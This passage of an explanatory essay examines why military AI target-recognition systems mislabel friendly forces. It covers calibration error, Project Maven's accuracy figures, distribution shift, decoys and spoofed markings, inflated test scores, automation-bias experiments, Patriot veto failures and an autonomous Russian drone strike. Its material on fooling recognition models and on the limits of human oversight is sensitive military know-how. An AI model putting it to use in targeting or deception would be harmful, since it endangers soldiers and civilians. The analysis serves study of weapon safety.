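where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ₖ is the group's accuracy and *c*ₖ is its average confidence. Here is an invented test with 100 answers.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 |
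| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |

The error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 10.5 percentage points. The model is most overconfident in the top group, where a crew is most likely to act.

A low calibration error does not guarantee that friendly forces are safe. In a test with 950 enemy vehicles and 50 friendly ones, a crude model could label every vehicle hostile with 95% confidence. It would be right 95% of the time, so its calibration error would be zero, even though it had labelled every friendly vehicle hostile. If the same model were then used where friendly and enemy vehicles were equally common, it would still report 95% confidence but be right half the time.

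Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes that displays show the calibration error beside the score, for example "92% confident" with a margin of 15%. That would be less misleading than 92% alone. But the margin would come from past tests, so it would be no wider for a vehicle those tests had left out.

Engineers can also reduce inflated confidence after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing 4, 1 and 0 by 2 cuts the 94% to 74% without changing the label. The engineers choose the divisor that best matches confidence to accuracy on images they kept out of training, so the correction is reliable only for images of that kind. Images from another sensor might need a much larger divisor, and finding it requires labelled images from that sensor.

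### The Air Force experiment

A US Air Force experiment suggests how large the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy can become. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes at length a first-hand account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* listed the article on 13 December 2021.

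An experimental target-recognition program performed well under ideal conditions. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second set, Simpson said, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

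The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment could not show which change caused the poor performance. The angle is a plausible cause, because a missile launcher shows wheels, a cab and a long tube from the side but looks roughly like a rectangle from above. A model that had learned to rely on the side view would have few familiar features to use in an overhead image.

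Simpson's wording is also imprecise. He may have meant that the model's average stated confidence was 90%, or that it gave a confident answer nine times out of ten. On the first reading, its expected calibration error was at least 65 percentage points, because that error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence (90%) and overall accuracy (25%). "Accurate" could refer to the missiles the program found or to the labels it gave. Simpson didn't name the model or say how many images were used. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One described a test. The result is good evidence of overconfidence, but because Simpson mentioned no friendly objects, it doesn't show how often such a program would label a friend hostile.

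Simpson said the algorithm was not at fault because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. The wrong data explains the poor accuracy better than it explains the confidence. Any model will do badly on views missing from its training data, but designers can choose whether it must still give a confident answer.

Suitable training data may be hard to get. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that a model becomes brittle when its training data contain too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Driverless-car developers can film more pedestrians, but armed forces cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from all sides. Their archives may hold a huge amount of overhead imagery and almost nothing from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. These can supply the missing angles,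 but they will show only the weather, damage and camouflage that the developers thought to include.

The experiment shows one kind of distribution shift, a change in the targets' appearance. The mix of objects can also change, as when an allied brigade moves into an area where earlier images showed only the enemy. The correct label for an identical picture can change too, as when one army captures the other's tank. All of these changes are likely in war. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, argued in a report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that data from a real battlefield will always vary more than the data developers use to build and test a system.

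### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures for a military recognition system in use come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. The project has since produced a decision-support tool called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images or drone video, and people check the labels.

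In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Military Times gives the same figures and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It credits Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so both accounts rest on the same source. Neither gives the date of the tests, the number of images or the kinds of object involved.

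An overall figure like 60% depends heavily on which images the testers included. A model that is right 70% of the time in clear weather and 30% in bad weather will score 60% if a quarter of the test images show bad weather, and 50% if half of them do. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also reports that Maven's training images came mainly from deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere.

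Earlier figures for Maven seem to contradict each other. A week into its first combat trials, in late 2017, Maven's algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when it was first used in Somalia.

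Two different accuracy figures could both be true of the same software, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose 100 vehicles and people are in view. The software finds 80 of them but also draws 120 boxes around bushes, shadows and rocks. It has found 80% of the vehicles and people, but 60% of its boxes are wrong. Manson's description of the first version in Somalia fits this pattern. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it picked up everything. Its boxes also flickered on and off because it assessed each video frame separately, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

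Maven has very probably improved since the Bloomberg report, but there is little public evidence for this. CSIS wrote in 2026 that performance had improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the Army's exercises of 2023 and 2024, and that features then in development were now in wide use, but it gave no accuracy figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has run Maven's computer-vision work, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that one of its aims is to have models that "meet or exceed" human performance. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one from Maven. Accreditation is a good sign, but outsiders cannot tell how often the models are wrong without the criteria and the results.

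There is better evidence that people can repair a model once they notice a problem. Early in 2022, Maven's AI was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks", Manson said in a podcast, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The targeting cell gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find Russian tanks. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with Maven's users and developers, describes soldiers who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because they had time to look at the images and recognise the mistakes. If a weapon identifies its own targets and attacks within seconds, people may not see a mistake until after the attack.

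The Maven figures don't show how often the system marks friendly forces as targets. Its map outlines possible targets in yellow, and outlines friendly forces and no-strike sites, such as hospitals, in blue. If the blue outlines depend on units reporting their positions, a friendly vehicle that is off the network will have no blue outline, and the vision model may well give it a yellow one.

### How a friend comes to look like an enemy

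Reconnaissance images mostly show the enemy. An army could easily photograph its own vehicles, but someone has to think to do it with the same sensors and from the same distances and angles. Photographing allies' vehicles takes more effort, and small or late-joining allies are the easiest to leave out.

Confident errors are clearest when a model has learned one enemy type very well. To help drones recognise ships, the Maven team collected a huge amount of data on Chinese vessels, and in demonstrations the algorithms could sometimes pick out a Chinese destroyer. An allied destroyer has a similar hull, mast and gun. If the training set contains many Chinese destroyers, plenty of fishing boats and few allied warships, the model will probably label the allied destroyer as Chinese.

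Manson said that target recognition on such drones had not been successful so far. She said the fallback planners had in mind for a war at sea was to treat everything in a given area as the enemy's and accept algorithms that can detect a ship but not identify it. Whoever draws the area, rather than the model, would then determine which ships are treated as hostile. Nothing else would protect a friendly ship if it strayed into the area or a drone strayed out of it. Manson added that commanders would need to be very careful of their own vessels.

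The problem is harder when both sides use the same equipment. Small Wars Journal gives a hypothetical example in which a model labels a coalition partner's Soviet-designed T-72 tank hostile with 89% confidence. The figure is invented, but this kind of error is real, and armies have faced the same problem with human identification, as with the Syrian and Iraqi tanks of 1991. The model may recognise the tank correctly and still be wrong about who owns it, which the image may not show.

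Target-recognition software can be confidently wrong when both sides use the same vehicle. Suppose 80% of the T-72s in the training data belonged to the enemy. If nothing in the image shows who owns a T-72, the best possible score for any of them is "hostile, 80%", and more pictures of T-72s would not improve it. That score is perfectly calibrated as long as the mix stays the same, but if the firing threshold is 75%, every friendly T-72 counts as a target. Captured vehicles make this worse because they change sides faster than developers can relabel the data and retrain the software. Only information from outside the image, such as a reported position or an IFF reply, can separate friendly T-72s from hostile ones, unless the owners have added markings that the sensor can see.

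Camouflage hides those markings too. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, though this is a developer's estimate rather than a test result. He was talking about missed enemies, but friendly troops also use nets and branches. A friendly vehicle is in no danger from a model that misses it completely, but it is at risk if the model can detect a vehicle without being able to tell whose it is.

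Decoys exploit the model's reliance on appearance. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in late 2020, in the 18th Airborne Corps' first exercise with the technology, teams used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open. This counted as finding the target, but in a war an inflatable tank would be a decoy, and identifying it as a target would be an error. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a simpler trick, in which researchers made a model mistake an apple for an iPod by sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on it. An enemy could similarly copy the panels or symbols that friendly vehicles carry. If developers responded by making the model ignore such markings, friendly crews would lose a protection they rely on.

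Damage and unusual views cause errors without any enemy effort. A tank may have lost its turret or be riding on a transporter, with only its rear visible from behind a wall. On small drone boats, spray on the lens sometimes stopped an algorithm from tracking a ship, Manson told Hendrix. When the view clears, the software has to determine whether the ship it detects is the one it was tracking. A wrong match would attach the old ship's hostile label to a different ship. In a similar failure in 1994, the AWACS crew lost the friendly label for the Black Hawks when the helicopters disappeared behind mountains.

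### Can software recognise what it has never seen?

Many of these errors would do less harm if the model could output "unknown". In a video presentation in October 2020, an executive at a military sensor company showed an algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Popular Science reported that, in the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

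Adding an "other" label to the list helps with harvesters if the developers include them among the "other" examples, but developers cannot collect examples of everything a camera might see. The alternative is a separate check of whether an image resembles the training data at all.

One such check takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which preserves the overall level that softmax discards. The result is about 4.1 for the tank, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, and about −5.9 for the harvester, with −6, −9 and −10. The two had identical percentages, but a cut-off at zero separates them. Another check measures how far an image is from the training images, based on the patterns that the model's later layers extract. A third trains several models separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning. This takes more computing power, which is scarce on a small drone.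 It also fails when the models share a gap in their training data, because they may all make the same mistake.

All these methods for detecting unfamiliar objects work best when the object looks very different from the training data, but friendly forces often look similar to it. An allied destroyer looks much like a Chinese one, and a captured T-72 in friendly use is the same type of tank the model was trained to recognise. A model can score highly at rejecting cows and tractors and still label an ally's armoured vehicle hostile.

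Setting the cut-off to catch more unfamiliar objects also makes the check wrongly flag more familiar ones. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones. Among 980 familiar objects and 20 unfamiliar ones, it will correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 49. Most of its warnings are false, for the same base-rate reason that made many "hostile" labels wrong in the earlier example. A crew may start to ignore the warnings, and a developer under pressure may loosen the cut-off until they become rare. A check tuned on clear images will also have different error rates in snow. It may flag everything, including tanks that the model would have recognised, so developers have to test both the check and the classifier under changed conditions.

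Correctly labelling an aircraft "unknown" does not by itself prevent friendly fire. The F/A-18s returning towards the *Gettysburg* appeared as "unknown", and the watch team took them for missiles. The label helps only if the rules require a crew or weapon to hold fire and look again. Larry Lewis, an analyst cited by Brookings, recommends "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed vehicle moves closer for a better view despite the risk of being destroyed. This suits a reconnaissance drone better than a ship facing an incoming cruise missile.

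### Choices that make a model look better than it is

Developers can be overconfident about their own model without being dishonest, often because the test set is too similar to the training set. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second gives 300 pictures of the same tank in the same field. If developers shuffle the frames and set a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test picture will have a close copy in the training set, and the score will mostly measure memorization. Reserving whole locations, days and sensors for testing gives a lower score that is closer to what a crew will experience. The Air Force in effect did this when it switched sensors in its experiment, and the good result disappeared.

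Repeated tuning also inflates scores. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 images. Their scores will vary by chance, and if the versions make independent errors, the best will typically score about 87%. The team picks that version and reports 87%, but it will score about 80% on new images. Calibration results are inflated in the same way when engineers adjust a threshold or a temperature on the images they later use to report calibration. Maven's developers work in 90-day cycles of testing and rework, which is a sensible way to improve a model quickly, but each cycle needs new test images to give a meaningful result.

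A single average can then hide what happens to friendly forces. In this invented test, the model looks good overall.

| Vehicles in the test | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Wrongly labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 900 | 873 | 97% | – |
| Friendly | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 933 | 93% | 30 |

A brochure could truthfully quote 93% accuracy even though the software labels 30% of friendly vehicles as hostile. Nobody would find that error rate without counting the friendly vehicles separately. Even that count might not reveal a difference in error rates between the army's own tanks, which the model had seen often, and an ally's, which it hadn't.

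Test results also depend on the labels that testers treat as correct. Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps described the corps' checks in an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. When the software identifies a tank, an analyst confirms it, and the corps compares the results with a baseline from 2020. This catches false detections, but analysts who look only at what the software has marked will not find the tanks it missed. Analysts also make mistakes, about one time in six if the 84% figure is typical. To help prevent friendly fire, the analyst would also have to confirm whose tank it is.

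## Can a human operator stop a mistaken attack?

A human operator can stop some mistaken attacks, but much depends on what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) distinguished three arrangements. The weapon may wait for a person to approve each attack (a "human in the loop"), attack unless a person vetoes it ("on the loop"), or attack when nobody can intervene in time ("out of the loop"), for example because it has no radio link.

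The evidence on operators approving attacks comes from experiments with simulated AI advice. For operators vetoing attacks, it comes from Patriot's older automation, and for weapons with no link to an operator, from a Russian drone that used machine learning.

### When a person must approve each attack

The main danger with human approval is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A person may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Someone who approves targets is more likely to make the first error, by approving an attack on a friendly vehicle that the software has marked as hostile.

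Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds after getting AI advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice pictures with feedback, each person judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

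People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

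The experiment is better evidence about how easily AI advice sways people than about how often it misleads them. It mainly measured how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. No lives depended on the answers, and the participants found the task very hard. They averaged 53% during practice, with no time limit, when guessing would have given them 50%. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. The fall at the top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

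Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested people more like those who might do this job. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, using only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide. The cadets did so in 3.9% of these trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

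Those percentages understate the problem. Judging by the trial counts, they are shares of all the easier AI trials, including the half or so in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Even these figures leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, because they had no reason to change their answer. With a real weapon, they would also approve the attack.

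The cadets' advantage may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't establish that. Cadets scored 77% during practice and the public 52%, and although the analysis adjusted for this gap, the groups could differ in other ways. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. They were also students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so their results may not apply to tired soldiers in their tenth hour on watch.

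Automation bias was probably rarer in the study than it would be in real use, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Most targeting displays show the software's box and label from the start, so the operator never forms a separate opinion.

### Knowing how reliable the aid is

To use advice sensibly, an operator needs some idea of how often it is right. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. In the comparison group from the public, what people were told about the testing had almost no effect.

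The experimenters had set the advice to be right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets' response looks sensible, but they relied on a description that had no connection to the accuracy of the advice. An army could make the same mistake by trusting a system because of the claims in its sales brochure.

Nobody in either experiment received an actual reliability figure, and a simple calculation shows why one would help. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 75% of vehicles correctly, friends and enemies are equally common, and the operator's errors are independent of the software's. If the software is right 90% of the time, then when the two disagree, the chance that the software is right is

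(0.90 × 0.25) / (0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 75%.

If the software is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 33%. The operator should usually believe the first system over their own eyes and overrule the second. An operator who has heard only that the software passed its tests cannot tell which system they are using.

An operator can believe the software without having enough evidence to fire. Even with the better system, one in four vehicles that the software labels hostile and the operator does not would be friendly. A sensible rule would have the operator look again whenever they disagree with the software, if the situation allows.

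A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a model therefore reduces the number of wrong labels, but may make people less likely to catch those that remain.

Telling operators to distrust the machine would not solve the problem, because people also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. They also report an experiment in which cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, but these figures are probably far too high. Only about half the trials had correct advice,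 so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected roughly nine correct recommendations in ten. The count seems to include everyone whose first answer already matched the advice.

### When a person can only veto

If an operator who can only veto attacks looks away, the weapon fires, whether the target is an enemy or a friend. A weapon that needs the operator's approval would not fire in that case, though an enemy might get through.

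In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. The best account of how crews coped comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

Hawley (2017) explained in *Patriot Wars* that the designers of Patriot's automatic mode adapted the control logic of Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles that came too fast for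 people to handle each step. The Army became very confident in the system, and then reduced crews' training and experience.

To veto a mistaken attack, an operator must watch a system that is nearly always right and notice the one time it is wrong, which people do badly. Their attention fades during long stretches in which nothing happens, and they come to believe that checks are unnecessary when the system has a good record. Operators who no longer do the work themselves also lose track of the wider situation, so they need time to understand a problem before they can decide whether to intervene. After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wrote in response that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

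His account of the Navy F/A-18 shootdown includes details that the Defense Science Board's summary left out, and shows how a veto can fail even when commanders are trying to be careful. After the loss of the Tornado, units had put their launchers on standby to give people a second look, since the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order effectively gave permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the radar had reported one, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

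Patriot crews can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had followed their Army training and probably didn't know they were shooting at an aircraft. If he is right, the ability to abort was of little use because nobody had a reason to use it.

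Hawley's paper is a personal account of one system, with no error rates and no comparison group. An unusual point in its favour is that he had drafted a paper on the dangers of automating air defence in 1992, before the 2003 war. He says an investigator who read that draft after the war told him it had predicted everything that happened. The Army later changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's labels. According to Hawley, similar incidents were still occurring by 2017 in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

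Like the Defense Science Board, he thought automatic modes were necessary against a heavy missile attack but unsuited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The same reasoning applies to machine-learning weapons, but Patriot cannot show how well people would supervise them, because it follows fixed rules that a crew can learn.

### What an operator needs in order to disagree

An operator needs enough time to examine a target before overruling a machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. With decision-support systems, the time pressure comes from the number of targets. An operator who reviews 12 proposed targets an hour has five minutes for each, but at 120 an hour has 30 seconds. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 staff. Much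 of that reduction in staff may be in clerical work, but if the number of targets grows and the number of reviewers does not, each target gets less attention. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Extra time helps little if the operator has no new information. An operator who sees the same blurred image the model used, with a box already drawn around the vehicle, will often make the same mistake. A useful check relies on information the model did not use, such as a reported position, a radio call to the nearest unit or a view from another angle.

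Several sources can agree and still be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. No AI was involved, and the platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. The intercepts may have been accurate, but they could establish only that an enemy was near, not that the people in the snipers' scopes were the enemy. The snipers and machine-gunners were looking at the same ridge, so they were perhaps closer to one source than two.

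Ramos thinks that software able to combine sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He opposes letting software make the decision because, he says, close combat takes a kind of judgement that computers lack. His own case supports the first point better than the second, since his judgement failed even though he had good people and plenty of information.

Training determines whether an operator can make use of time and information. Before 2003, Patriot crews practised rote drills, and the Army treated correct drills as proof of readiness. Crews trained this way can carry out a standard engagement but have little practice at noticing when something is unusual. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He recommends training on difficult cases that teach crews when to trust the system and when to check it more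 closely. He also says soldiers must stay in the job long enough to become good at it, which routine Army postings prevent.

The operator also needs the authority to refuse an attack without ruining their career. Following the machine is within the rules, but a junior soldier who holds fire on what proves to be a missile may lose the whole battery. Formal authority is not enough. In the *Gettysburg* case, an officer who could have overruled the ship gave no order for almost five minutes. Restricting authority also carries risks. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That greatly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley judged that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily Iraq fired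 no more ballistic missiles.

Designers and commanders settle most of the conditions for meaningful oversight long before an operator uses the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy organisation ARI, argues that these conditions are "largely fixed" once an AI weapon is in the field. That goes a little too far, since an army can improve training or add staff later, but it cannot easily add a second sensor or a few more seconds for the operator to decide if the weapon was built without them.

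### When nobody can reach the weapon

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone struck the wall of an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports the findings of a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

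The operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas to communicate with an operator. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Inside two of the drones, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold publicly for about $249. Its memory was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified targets. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable.

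Both sides more often use a different arrangement, in which an operator sees and picks a particular target on the screen and software steers the drone through the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. At Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose only an area and a type of object. Any judgement about whether people were nearby had to come before the launch, because nobody could act on new information once the drone was in the air.

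In this strike, a machine-learning weapon with no means of recall killed people. The victims were civilians in a city that Russia was attacking, so this was not friendly fire. It is also unclear whether recognition failed, because the drone seems to have selected the kind of object its makers intended and then missed. A link to the drone might have let an operator abort the attack, but only if the operator had seen the people and wanted to spare them.

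Armies remove the radio link between drone and operator because heavy jamming along the front stops many radio-controlled drones before they reach a target. Without the link, the drone has no signal to jam, and the operator gives off no transmissions for the enemy to locate. A recall command needs that link, so requiring one for every drone would mean losing many of them to jamming.

### Why Ukrainian troops shoot down their own drones

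Drones are also often lost to friendly fire. Ukrainian soldiers often cannot tell whose drone is overhead, so they sometimes shoot at any they see, jam every radio-controlled drone nearby, or cut the cables of fibre-optic drones. One soldier said everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which was relaying interviews by Business Insider. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. Nobody has published a count of these losses, and manufacturers stand to sell replacements, though several told Business Insider that they expected little extra business as a result.

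Soldiers, not machine-learning weapons, make these decisions, which are often reasonable. Rozhkov said it may be better to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away. If a soldier counts being hit as 100 times worse than losing a friendly drone, shooting makes sense whenever the chance that the drone is hostile exceeds about 1%. The threshold is this low because the drone is cheap and has nobody aboard. An automatic gun that followed the same rule would protect a trench well but seriously endanger a friendly helicopter flying low overhead.

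Units now try to prevent these losses by warning their neighbours when and from which direction a drone will pass. Delta, Ukraine's online battle-management system, has a layer for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones, so troops can check whether one of theirs should be overhead. This could reduce the losses, but UNIAN gives no figures to show that it has. It also depends on somebody entering the flight and on the soldier in the trench having time to look. Removing a drone's radio link to defeat enemy jamming makes it harder for its own side to recognise, because the drone can no longer report its position and troops can see only its planned route.

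None of these cases documents a machine-learning weapon attacking its own side, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. Investigators could determine how the Zaporizhzhia drones worked because the wreckage landed in enemy territory with its memory readable. If such a drone hit one of its own side's trenches, only that army would have the wreckage, and it would have little reason to publish what it found. The soldiers there might assume the drone was the enemy's.

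### One error, repeated across many copies

A person who approves each attack may well approve the first mistaken one, but can refuse the next once somebody reports the mistake. Scharre argues that this is the main safety benefit of human approval, and that an autonomous weapon lacks it. If the weapon misidentifies friendly vehicles, it can keep attacking them until it runs out of ammunition or somebody intervenes. Every other weapon with the same software is likely to have the same flaw. In the worst case, many of them would attack friendly forces at once, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

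Thousands of copies of one model could misjudge the same kind of vehicle in the same way on the same day. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them along a front are very unlikely to all make the same one. Scharre gives an example of a shared flaw from aviation, though it didn't involve weapons choosing targets. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Nobody had found the flaw in testing.

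Two invented cases show why shared errors matter even when the average error rate is low. Suppose an army launches 100 weapons and each meets one friendly vehicle. In the first case, each weapon has an independent 1% chance of attacking the vehicle. The army can expect one friendly-fire attack, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 300. In the second case, the software works perfectly on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day something, perhaps fresh snow or an ally's new camouflage, makes it misidentify friendly vehicles, and every weapon attacks. The average is still one attack per 100 weapons, but the army attacks 100 of its own vehicles on the day the software fails.

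Differences among human operators are a weaker protection than Scharre suggests. Soldiers share training, rules and displays, and Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software. If one faulty model labels targets for a hundred operators, their mistakes will no longer be independent. The operators can still stop if they hear of the problem.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that designers can limit the damage by making a weapon search only a set area for a set time and then destroy itself. Scharre's own comparison of two weapons supports part of this reply. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has reason to expect. The Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit only one target, and operators can stop launching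 more, but they may be unable to recall a Harpy that is already searching. A reusable drone with several missiles could do more damage than either. This part of the argument applies whether or not a weapon uses machine learning.

Suppose an army launches *r* single-use weapons an hour, each with a time limit that keeps it in the air for *L* hours, and launches stop *D* hours after something starts to confuse the software. The weapons that could make the error are the *r* × *L* already in the air when the confusion starts and the *r* × *D* launched after that, for a total of *r* × (*L* + *D*). At 20 launches an hour, the totals are as follows.

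| Time each weapon can stay up | Weapons at risk if launches stop after 1 hour | If launches stop after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 70 | 170 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 130 |
| 4.5 minutes | about 22 | about 122 |

These figures are upper limits, because a weapon attacks friendly forces only if it encounters them. If the army notices the problem within an hour, shortening the flight from 2.5 hours to 30 minutes more than halves the number at risk. If it takes six hours, the same change reduces the number by less than a quarter. A time limit therefore restricts what each weapon can do, but not how many the army launches before it notices the problem. The army takes longer to notice when weapons have no link, because they send back no pictures of what they hit.

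Area limits can do more to prevent friendly fire. If no friendly forces are in the area, even a weapon whose model labels every friendly vehicle hostile will not attack one. A strike far behind enemy lines may come close to meeting that condition. Near the front, the limit depends on the army knowing where its own units are, and the Black Hawk shootdown showed how that knowledge can fail. The weapon must also determine its own position, which is harder when the enemy jams satellite navigation. An area limit does not protect civilians inside the area, or people just outside it if the weapon misses.

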